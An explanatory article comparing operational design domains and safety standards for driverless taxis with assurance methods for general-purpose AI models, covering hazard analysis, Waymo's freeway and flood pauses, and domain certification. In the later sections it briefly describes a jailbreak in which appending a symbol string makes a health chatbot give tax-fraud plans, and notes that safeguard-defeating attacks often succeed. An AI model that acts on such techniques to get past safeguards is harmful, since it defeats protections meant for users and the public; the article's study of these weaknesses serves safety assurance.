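# Operational design domains and bounded-task assurance compared with the safety of general-purpose AI models

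## Judging a vehicle in its setting and a model on its own

Safety assurance means justifying a claim that a system will rarely or never cause certain harms. Engineers do this for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and, more recently, automated vehicles. Developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, most of them chosen by users) have adopted much of the vocabulary and some of the methods. How much of the method still applies depends on how these models differ from the systems it was developed for.

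A company runs driverless taxis in one city. It has mapped the streets, keeps the cars away from roads and weather they cannot handle, and owns and repairs the whole fleet. Passengers choose little besides where to get in and out. The stated conditions under which the cars may drive themselves are their operational design domain (ODD).

Another company sells a general-purpose model both as a public chat product and as an agent that reads files, runs programs and operates other software for a customer. A user may ask for a poem, a tax calculation, a diagnosis or malware. The company could not have listed all the possible tasks beforehand.

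The usual scale of driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). From Level 3 upward, the feature performs the complete driving task while engaged and is called an automated driving system (ADS). The taxis are at Level 4, so they never need a person to take over inside their ODD. A Level 5 car would drive wherever a human driver could.

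### Hazard, risk and harm

In older safety engineering, harm meant physical damage, above all to people. The definition later expanded to include psychological and environmental damage, and some writers on AI now add discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. Risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. A hazard is a state of the system in its surroundings that could lead to harm. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) gives the example of misclassifying a "slow down" sign in fog. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk, and Habli treats what counts as acceptable as a social rather than technical question.

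Under this definition, how hazardous an error is depends on its surroundings. Misreading a road sign is a hazard when there is a school round the bend, but much less of one when the road is empty. A chat product that states ten times the right dose of a medicine creates a hazard if the reader has the medicine to hand, but hardly any if the reader is writing a detective novel. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take the strict view that all hazards lie in the environment, so it makes no sense to discuss the safety of a mechanism without one. They point to the American aviation regulator, the FAA, which certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane.

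In the classical usage that Bloomfield and Rushby follow, safety concerns harm the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. A taxi hitting a cyclist is a safety problem, while a hacker taking control of its brakes is a security problem that soon becomes a safety problem as well. Habli instead distinguishes the two by intent, treating unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event.

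For taxis these definitions nearly always agree. For the general-purpose model they disagree about a case that worries developers a lot, in which a user asks for help with a weapon and gets it. Nobody attacked the system in order to damage it, and the harm flows outward, so this is a safety problem when classified by direction but a security problem when classified by intent. People who work on AI mostly avoid the question by calling all of it "safety". That is harmless until someone tries to apply an automotive standard, because the car industry wrote its standards around the distinction between safety and security.

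### Broken parts and inadequate designs

Dangerous failures are of two kinds, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's overview of functional safety (IEC, 2022). Random hardware failures happen as parts degrade, such as when a resistor burns out or a valve sticks. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and fit a spare. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, software, maintenance or later modification. A design mistake is present in every copy from the day it ships, so a spare that runs the same software will fail at the same moment as the original.

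Designers in the 1970s focused mainly on random failures. But the IEC overview cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents in chemical plants and machinery, in which well over half of the failures originated before the equipment entered service. The primary cause was specification in 44% of the incidents, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. With only 34 incidents, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the share for specification is too large to dismiss.

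ISO 26262 is the road-vehicle standard for both sorts of failure. It evolved from the IEC's general standard, IEC 61508, and *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes it as the backbone of the field. Analysts rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the people involved could control it, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, and a higher level requires more rigorous development. Nobody aboard a driverless taxi can steer, so the rating for control does little to lower the level.

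All of this assumes that something has malfunctioned. A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) means freedom from unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the specification or performance is inadequate for the situation.

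*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) proposes a classification that separates hardware and software faults from performance limitations. For example, a radar whose amplifier has lost power has a hardware fault, and a radar with an error in its embedded software has a software fault. ISO 26262 covers both. A radar with no fault may still pick up a signal that has bounced off several surfaces and report an object that is not there. This is a performance limitation, which ISO 21448 covers.

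Under the same sorting, most of what people fear from general-purpose models would fall on the SOTIF side, if the car industry's standards covered it at all. Memory chips in data centres do fail, and the software that serves the model does have bugs, but usually nothing has broken when a chat product invents a legal precedent or an agent deletes the wrong folder.

ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". Cybersecurity at least has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) counts as the third that an automated vehicle must meet. For feature abuse, the draft text on the site of the standards seller GlobalSpec gives the example of a driver who uses a substitute hand to fool the sensor that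 checks for hands on the wheel. A user who tricks a chat product into writing what its developer trained it to refuse is doing much the same thing. Tricks like the substitute hand are a marginal concern in vehicle safety, but their counterpart for models is one of the main things that developers test for.

The car industry is still revising the safety methods that AI developers could borrow, in large part because of learned components. ISO 21448 handles inadequate designs separately from the faults covered by ISO 26262, because its drafters judged that the two need different remedies. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that engineers must now coordinate two sets of activities, and that the standard is vague on how to turn a risk target for the whole vehicle into a performance target for one component. A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to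 AI components.

### Downstream and upstream

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the two approaches downstream and upstream safety. Downstream safety is the traditional approach, in which engineers assess a system in its context of use. Developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) mostly practise upstream safety, assessing what a model can do before anyone has decided what it will be used for.

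Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the controls include limiting the force it can apply to a person and taking great care over the integrity of its control software. In a factory the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch the robot's autonomy off before they start work and back on from a safe distance. An engineer who tested the robot on a bench without knowing where it would be used could measure its grip precisely but would not know which of these controls to prioritise.

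Upstream work considers harms beyond physical injury caused by the product, including help with bioweapons, political manipulation and cyberattacks. Developers update models quickly and users adapt them after release, so a single decision to deploy a model provides less assurance of safety than it does for an aircraft. Upstream work also studies capability, which is why several developers have adopted capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. McDermid and colleagues note that such capabilities are not hazards in the engineer's sense. A model able to acquire resources and run copies of itself might use them for something terrible or something harmless.

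Car suppliers sometimes analyse the safety of a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262 allows this and calls the component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on such a case, found it more complex than analysing one actual design. The component was a flat electric motor that might go on each wheel, on each front wheel and the rear axle, or only at the rear, and the supplier had to think through every arrangement. If a few motor layouts make the analysis this difficult, it is not obvious what it could look like for a model whose uses nobody can list.

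Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, whereas in the evaluations that McDermid and colleagues reviewed, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. They question whether this is as bad as it looks, since that depends on the context of use. The two figures also measure different things, because the first is a rate per operation or hour and the second is a rate per deliberate attack. Estimating risk from the attack success rate would require knowing how often people attack and what they do with the output, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

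### Eight steps, and where they fail

Bloomfield and Rushby list eight simplified steps by which engineers use a known context, with an autopilot as the running example.

1. Environment: describe the world that the system will work in, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people involved.
2. System requirements: state what effect the system is to have on that world, such as holding altitude within a given range.
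3. Hazard analysis: look for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm, such as a pitch downward that nobody commanded.
4. Safety requirements: set constraints and acceptable failure rates, for instance that no single fault may bring about a catastrophe.
5. Requirements validation: establish that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate all the hazards, including new ones that the remedies introduce. A fire suppression system can itself fail.
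6. System specification: describe how the system is to work, and report any further hazards that come to light.
7. Implementation and verification: build the system and establish that it meets the safety requirements, through analysis in advance or through monitors that run alongside it.
8. Assurance case: argue that all of this, done in this particular way, justifies putting the system into service. "Safety case" is the older and narrower name.

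They say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a verification failure. They trace all the aircraft failures to requirements validation, and often through it to the four steps before. In the 737 MCAS crashes, which they call typical but egregious, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. The British study also found that specification was the largest cause.

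They apply the same list to AI. For any system that learns its behaviour from data, the specification and verification steps (6 and 7) are difficult because nobody has strong knowledge of how the system operates in a particular instance. The taxi company, for example, cannot write down how its network recognises a pedestrian. For foundation models, their term for general-purpose models, steps 1 to 5 are also difficult, because without a known application there is no environment to describe and so nothing to analyse for hazards.

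If aviation is a guide, the model's developer is weakest at exactly the steps where accidents begin. But aviation is a limited guide. Aircraft software has a clean record at verification because engineers wrote it and can read it, so that record doesn't justify confidence in learned systems, including the taxis.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must carry out steps 1 to 5. But Habli points out that the firm deploying a general-purpose model often has too little access to the model and its training data to judge how likely harm is. The party that knows the setting is therefore often not the one that knows the model. Chat products have a different problem, because the company that trained the model also runs the application and has full access to the model, but users determine the setting. As a partial remedy, Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers take representative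 applications, both ordinary and worst-case, through all eight steps. This would at least show whether the proposed assurance methods are adequate for some applications.

Vehicle developers bring four main kinds of evidence to the last step: miles driven, tests in scenarios, analysis of the design (including any independent checker that can override the learned system), and records of incidents and monitoring after release. Each has a rough counterpart for a general-purpose model, such as counts of conversations, evaluations, and reports of misuse. All four kinds hold only under stated conditions, which for the taxis are the ODD.

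## The operational design domain of an automated vehicle

SAE's taxonomy defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system, or one feature of it. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. ASAM, an association that standardises data formats for automotive testing, adds in its draft OpenODD language that each feature has only one ODD. A motorway pilot that works by day and by night therefore has a single ODD covering both, and a car that also has a parking function has two ODDs.

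Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE defines neither "operating condition" nor "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same ODD differently. Standards bodies have partly addressed this by agreeing on a list of what an ODD should cover.

### Writing the domain down

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published its list as PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020). PAS 1883 informed an international standard, ISO 34503 (2023). BSI withdrew the 2020 edition in March 2025, and the current edition, *PAS 1883:2025*, is a guide to applying ISO 34503.

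Both standards sort conditions into three groups. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, tunnels and temporary structures like road works. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Much of the 2020 text concerns measurement. An ODD must give rainfall in millimetres per hour and state the period and area of the measurement, because a shower can change within seconds and over tens of metres. BSI suggests calling rain light below 2.5 mm/h, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. The bands for snow depend instead on how far a person can see through it.

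A short ODD for the driverless taxi service might look like this. The values are invented.

| Attribute | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | The mapped part of the city | Everywhere else |
| Roads | Main, distributor and minor roads | Motorways |
| Surface | Asphalt, dry or wet | Ice, snow, flooding |
| Road works | Signed works with a lane left open | Closed roads |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over a minute | Anything heavier |
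| Fog | Visibility of 200 m or more | Visibility below 200 m |
| Light | Daylight, or night with street lighting | Unlit streets at night |
| Connectivity | Working mobile link to support staff | No link |
| Traffic | Vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, animals | – |
| Taxi's speed | Up to 50 km/h, or 30 km/h in rain above 2.5 mm/h | Anything faster |

The last row makes one attribute depend on another. BSI warns that a checklist can lose such dependencies, whereas an ODD written in sentences can record them. But sentences can also leave out details that a checklist includes. In one of BSI's examples, an off-road trial in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, the checklist allows standing water in "small depths only", while the version in sentences allows standing water without limiting its depth.

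### The domain and the world

An ODD describes what engineers built the car to handle, which may differ from what is on the street. ASAM calls the real conditions the operational domain (OD). Shakeri expresses the difference in set theory. Suppose that attributes A₁ to Aₙ describe the world, and that each has a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain is the set of all combinations:

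OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a set of statements, each comparing one attribute with a value. In the simplest case they are joined by "and", and the ODD is the part of the OD where all of them are true. The values around the car at this moment are a single point in the OD, called the current operational domain (COD). Monitoring the ODD means checking whether that point satisfies the specification:

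COD ∈ ODD if and only if Spec(COD) = true

In Shakeri's example, a system may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. The point (motorway, no pedestrian, 55 km/h) is inside the ODD. If somebody climbs over the barrier, the point becomes (motorway, pedestrian, 55 km/h) and the car is outside the ODD, although its driving hasn't changed. The car controls its speed but not whether a pedestrian appears. Even this small example contains a translation error, because the English sentence allows speeds "up to" 60 km/h but the formula requires less than 60.

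The taxi's ODD does not mention smoke, so whether the taxi may drive through it depends on the rule for omitted conditions. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification allows all values of any attribute it omits, so the taxi may drive through smoke of any thickness. A restrictive reading would forbid smoke and every other condition the ODD does not mention.

ISO also defines the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions in the place where an operator means to deploy the system. A city council could describe these conditions without having a particular vehicle in mind. If the taxi company's city has icy mornings, the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD, and the company needs a plan for them.

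### What happens at runtime

BSI requires an ADS to monitor its ODD attributes while driving, but neither PAS 1883 nor ISO 34503 specifies how. In outline, the system obtains a value for each attribute, compares the values with the specification, checks for signs that any value is about to cross its limit, and responds.

Suppose rain over the city increases from 2 to 9 mm/h in twenty minutes. The taxi gets its position from a map and satellite signals, and measures rainfall with its own sensors or gets it from a weather service. Above 2.5 mm/h it slows to 30 km/h, a degraded mode of driving. When the rain reaches 6 mm/h and is still increasing, the control room stops accepting bookings, and any taxi with a passenger either finishes a short trip or looks for somewhere to pull over. It should be stopped at the kerb before the rain reaches 7.6 mm/h. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven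 Architecture* (2026) describes monitors of this kind, which react to an approaching limit before normal driving becomes unsafe.

A Level 3 car could ask its driver to take over, but nobody in the taxi can drive, so the taxi must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This is the stable state, usually a safe stop, that an ADS reaches when it cannot continue its trip. The manoeuvre needed to get there can cause a crash if done badly. Stopping in a live lane is easier than finding a place to stop at the kerb, but it leaves the passengers exposed to traffic. The same paper cites research in which both the timing of the manoeuvre and the stopping strategy affected safety after a fault.

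Faults can shrink a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) gives both limitations and failures as reasons for degraded driving or a minimal risk condition. For instance, a taxi that loses a sensor might still be fit for slow driving in daylight, so its remaining ODD would be a subset of the original.

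*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses the example of automated trucks that drive between depots to set out what a developer must show about a vehicle leaving its ODD. The paper treats such exits as inevitable on open roads. The top claim is that a truck leaving its ODD does not cause unreasonable risk. To support it, the developer argues that the truck correctly classifies the value of each attribute, that it detects from those values that it has left the ODD, and that this detection triggers the manoeuvre.

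An ADS can also switch in and out of its ODD repeatedly when conditions fluctuate around a limit. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of an ADS that is outside its ODD whenever network latency exceeds 250 ms. The taxi company could avoid repeated switching by stopping service at 7.6 mm/h of rain and resuming only below, say, 5 mm/h.

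### Why a boundary makes evidence usable

Let p be the share of operating time that the taxis spend inside their ODD, r_in the rate of serious crashes there, and r_out the rate outside. The total rate is:

R = p × r_in + (1 − p) × r_out

The table applies this to a million hours of operation, using invented numbers. It divides the time outside the operational design domain by whether the taxi detected that it had left, because a taxi that detected the exit is already slowing down or stopping.

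| Situation | Hours | Serious crashes per million hours | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | 998,000 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Outside, exit detected | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Outside, exit undetected | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 6.018 |

The taxis spend a thousandth of their time outside the ODD without detecting it, and that time accounts for 83% of the expected crashes. The company would reduce the total by about 8% if it made its taxis twice as safe inside the ODD, but by about 41% if it detected half of the exits that it now misses. Undetected time would have to drop to about 200 hours in the million before it contributed no more crashes than driving inside the ODD.

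Miles driven inside the ODD only help to estimate r_in. To use them to support a safety claim about the whole service, the company must also show that its taxis seldom leave the ODD undetected, or that little harm results when they do. The ODD's boundary divides the question of whether the service is safe, which is unmanageable as a whole, into parts that need different evidence. It also defines what test scenarios have to cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats every safety claim as conditional on the defined ODD.

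A Level 5 car has no such division. ISO describes its ODD as unlimited, so p is always 1 and r_in has to cover all roads and weather. It is hard to see what sample of driving would represent all those conditions.

Even with a boundary, r_in is an average that depends on the mix of conditions. The rate of 1 in the table might come from 0.5 crashes per million hours in dry weather and 3 in rain, with rain 20% of the time. In a season with rain 40% of the time, r_in would be 1.5, even though the taxis and their ODD had not changed. ASAM's language is partly meant to let developers measure how often a system encounters particular attribute values, which they need to know to adjust r_in for a different mix of conditions.

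### Weaknesses of the boundary

A car's sensors cannot measure some attributes of its ODD. Shakeri gives the example of a vehicle that cannot measure smoke. Sensors can measure rain only roughly, and BSI warns that rainfall at the car's exact location may be far higher than the average. A car outside its ODD may drive normally for a while. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* describes a hypothetical system that can still drive but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If an error then occurs, stopping safely may be "a matter of luck".

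Conditions that are permitted individually can also be dangerous in combination. An automated taxi may be able to handle moderate rain, low sun and a speed of 30 km/h separately but not together. Ten attributes with three bands each give 59,049 combinations. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that the range of a single parameter can be quite evident, but the connections between parameters are often almost impossible to define beforehand.

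They propose deriving the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded operating condition known to belong to the ODD becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped function αᵢ around it, equal to 1 at the point and falling towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into one score for any new condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If a condition known to be outside also reaches it, the algorithm narrows the function that contributes most to that score, and repeats this until all the known outside conditions score below the threshold. The resulting boundary can exclude a bad combination of values without excluding each value on its own, which a list of minimum and maximum values cannot do. Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic benchmarks and one aviation case, so its value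 for city driving is unproven. The method also cannot account for a variable that nobody recorded.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, studied combinations of operating conditions for automated valet parking. They traced hazards back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed, then used decision trees to refine the limits from simulation runs. In the refined rules, the permitted speed depends on the combination of light, visibility, sun angle and rain. But the published rules contradict each other. One puts the car outside the ODD at any speed above 43.79 km/h, while another, under otherwise identical conditions, puts it inside the ODD above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. The rules should therefore not be used to run a car, though they do show that limits interact.

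*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that it is impossible to enumerate every conceivable driving situation. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, and asks only that an ODD be complete relative to a stated list. That is reasonable for a file format, but it does not protect against whatever the list omits.

Learned components make this worse because developers mostly use machine learning where nobody can fully specify the operating domain, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. A system's written limits also do not always match the limits of its training data. For example, the taxi's ODD allows pedestrians, but the training images may include nobody carrying a large mirror. A taxi that meets such a person is still inside its ODD by every attribute in the table, so a monitor that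 checks only those attributes will not react.

The last weakness is commercial, because each restriction reduces the number of trips an operator can sell. A taxi service that stops for rain loses fares on the days when demand is highest. Without freeways, robotaxis must take other routes, which may considerably change the length and cost of rides, as Engadget noted in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Operators therefore always have a reason to widen the domain, and a weaker one to narrow it before something goes wrong.

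### Widening the domain in stages

BSI expects developers to add attributes and values gradually. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has widened its service by weather, place and road type. It reported in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its system could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was working on snow. It tested for months in three more cities before opening there in September 2026, and at first admitted only a limited number of riders, according to ABC Color's *Waymo estrena robotaxis en tres nuevas ciudades de EE.UU* (2026). Its competitor Zoox chose its next test cities partly for their conditions: Houston for heat, heavy rain and flooding, and San Diego for freeways and coastal fog. Zoox planned to start by having people drive ordinary cars there to map the streets.

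Freeways have been harder for Waymo's robotaxis, which began using them in California in November 2025. In May 2026 the company paused freeway driving because several cars had entered sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). It recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and the cars returned to freeways in July. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit after cars again entered construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In response, Waymo suspended all its US freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

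Waymo said that the recent construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and its cars still drive on ordinary streets. Eight days before it had to restrict its operational design domain by road type, the company expanded the domain geographically, enlarging its Bay Area service to 350 square miles, as KALW reported in *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026).

BSI's 2020 list includes road works, so this kind of event was foreseeable. The cars either performed badly inside their ODD or failed to detect or respond to leaving it, depending on whether Waymo counted closed freeway sections as part of the ODD. In either case, the DMV and Waymo's remedy was to exclude all freeways, which a map can reliably identify, because the cars could not be relied on to handle closures there. This is crude because it also rules out all the freeway driving that went well. According to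 CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV will review the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo dealt with floods in a similar way. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. It resumed service in San Antonio in September, after software updates that included floodwater detection, and opened it to all riders in October, as KSAT reported in *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

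Expanding the domain in stages limits how many people a mistake can affect, and the company can reverse an expansion. But each stage adds conditions that were previously outside the domain, so the evidence collected so far is least informative about them. A million hours of safe driving on city streets give little information about how the vehicle will handle a closed lane at freeway speed. The company has to gather new evidence for each stage, and some of it will come from trips with paying passengers.

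### Three conditions

An ODD can do its job only under three conditions:

1. The developer chooses the conditions of use and can withhold the system from all others. Otherwise p and r_in describe an intention and not the actual service.
2. The system can detect whether those conditions hold. This keeps the undetected share of the time small.
3. A safe fallback exists for when they do not hold, which keeps r_out low once the system has detected an exit.

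Waymo could take every car off the freeways at once because it runs the whole service. It had much less control over whether a car on Route 101 would recognise a closed construction zone, and failing to recognise one would not trigger a fallback manoeuvre.

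## Attempts to set a domain for general-purpose models

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, has proposed giving general-purpose models an operational design domain (ODD). In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that it is not practical to assess the risk of such a model without a defined operating envelope, because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks.

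Her main comparison is with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She thinks a company should say what its model is for and assess it for that use, and that it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating the model for every conceivable task first.

Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make a model's goals and behaviour match human values. She treats alignment as a system requirement, which states what the system should do. For example, a taxi should get into the correct lane before a turn. Her corresponding safety requirement forbids the taxi from crossing a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². A taxi could always reach the correct lane and still cause crashes on the way.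 She therefore argues that a developer needs a hazard analysis however good its intentions for the system are.

### Five categories and one medication question

Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an invented use of the chat product, in which a woman with kidney disease asks how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain.

| Category | What it covers | Medication example |
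|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | 17 fields, including health, law, finance and defence | Human health |
| Users and agents | People who use, own or label the data or model, or whom it describes, and nine roles for a "human in the loop" | A member of the public; no pharmacist checks the answer |
| Vector | Where a hazard enters or spreads: physical parts, data, model, software, interface, deployment | The chat window, where she does not mention her kidneys |
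| Protected characteristics | 19 entries, including age, disability, pregnancy and language | Health status |
| Assets | What an organisation must protect, such as data, computing power, staff and money | Health details in the stored conversation |

Assessors start from one application and go through the other categories, looking for hazards that arise from their interaction. They record each hazard in a table with its source, trigger and possible effects. They rate its severity on four levels and its frequency on five, and combine these ratings into a hazard risk index. They then propose mitigations and rate the hazard again, repeating this until no undesirable risk remains.

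In the ibuprofen example, the model states the usual adult dose, which suits most people but can injure someone with kidney disease. The source of the hazard is a design that lets the model give doses without asking about the user's health, and the trigger is the user's incomplete question. The severity is catastrophic because the injury could be fatal. One mitigation is to have the model ask about kidney disease, pregnancy and other medicines before it gives a dose. But the company would then store more health information about its users, which would make a data leak more serious.

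Narrowing the question to one use lets pharmacists agree on what a correct answer contains. Testers can then draw up a set of users, some with kidney disease, count how often the model asks about the disease or warns about it, and repeat the test after the mitigation. Neither group could do this if the company asked only whether its model was safe.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They based their questions on Reddit posts, and professionals in the two fields invented people of low, medium and high vulnerability who might ask them. The models answered without any information about the user. Another model, o3, then scored the answers for safety from 1 to 7, once without the user's profile and once with it.

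Without the profile, o3 rated the answers about 5 ("safe"). With the profile, it rated the same answers 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability users but only 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability users. For medium-vulnerability users, the rating for health advice dropped to 4, while the rating for financial advice barely changed. An average safety score therefore depends on the mix of users, much as a taxi's crash rate inside its ODD depends on the mix of weather.

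In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the gap would close if users supplied some of the missing facts themselves. They added one, three or five personal details to each question, chosen either by what users said they would disclose or by what professionals considered relevant. Neither set of details fully closed the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, because they did not formally validate o3's scores against human ratings, and o3 may mark down any answer after reading about a frail person. But the gap was in the same direction for all three models in both fields.

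Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood out of scope, so the ibuprofen hazard has a severity rating but no frequency, and the assessors cannot complete its risk index. Her method also produces many combinations to consider. Counting only the six main vectors, the categories give 16 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 12,768 combinations for a single application, although an experienced team would dismiss most of them quickly.

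A bigger difference from a vehicle's ODD is that the taxonomy sets no limits. The taxi can stop when rainfall exceeds 7.6 mm/h. Khlaaf's categories help assessors think of hazards, but software cannot check them while someone is using the model. She requires a separate assessment for each intended use, which is useful only if the company can keep the model to that use or detect when it is being used for something else.

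### Testing the three conditions

A vehicle's ODD depends on three conditions, which are withholding, detection and a safe fallback. The chat company cannot meet the first, because users choose their tasks after it has released the product. A business that builds on the model may have a much narrower purpose. A pharmacy chain, for instance, might offer an assistant for medication questions only, but the underlying model can still write malware. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud, then provides a five-point plan when the user adds a string of symbols to the request. The paper also mentions a real meal-planning tool that produced toxic recipes when people entered toxic ingredients.

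A general-purpose model may be dangerous outside its intended use because it performs the new task well. Vehicle engineers have little experience with this problem. A self-driving taxi is dangerous outside its ODD because it may drive badly there, and an unexpected ability to drive well in snow would not make it hazardous.

Detection is harder still, because language has no measurable edge. Emde and colleagues try to define one mathematically. They call the set of unwanted responses F, and write L(y | x) for the probability that model L gives response y to prompt x. They call a model domain-certified at level ε if:

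L(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every response y in F

The certificate covers every prompt, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But nobody can list every unwanted response in F, so in practice Emde and colleagues certify against a finite sample of them. The certificate gives no guarantee about unwanted responses outside that sample, whereas the taxi's specification applies to any amount of rain, including amounts that its engineers never tested.

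Even for the sample, the certificate limits each response separately. Emde and colleagues suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one unwanted response a year. At about 315 million requests a year, any one listed response could appear at most about 0.3 times a year. If F contained a million responses that all reached this limit, they would total about 315,000 a year. This worst case is probably far above the real number, but the certificate alone does not rule it out.

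Some of the conditions that matter, such as the user's purpose, are not in the text. A nurse, a worried parent, a novelist and a poisoner could all use the same words to ask which dose of a drug is lethal. Even a perfect topic classifier would put all four requests in the same category. The company can ask users why they want to know, but the poisoner can lie.

The model comes closest to meeting the fallback condition. A chat product can refuse at any moment, which is easier than getting a driverless taxi out of a live lane. But refusing is not always safe. A parent whose child has just swallowed tablets needs to be told to call a poison centre, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may leave both copies incomplete. A user can also reword a refused request and try again with almost no effort.

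### What developers limit instead

Developers of general-purpose models do set boundaries, but these mostly limit something other than the task.

**Usage policies and refusals.** A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. It gives the company grounds for closing an account, but does not itself stop anyone. The company also trains the model to decline some requests. Emde and colleagues (2025) note that users can easily get around the common safeguards and that none is guaranteed to withstand future attacks.

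OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The models are supposed to work out what users, developers and OpenAI want, and not merely follow instructions literally. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Relying on intent may handle unforeseen requests better than a list of forbidden topics would, but it makes the boundary depend on the model's judgement of each request, so nobody can write the boundary down in advance and test against it. Khlaaf would presumably class faithfulness to intent as a system requirement. A model that faithfully helps someone carry out a plan to stop taking a medicine may still harm them.

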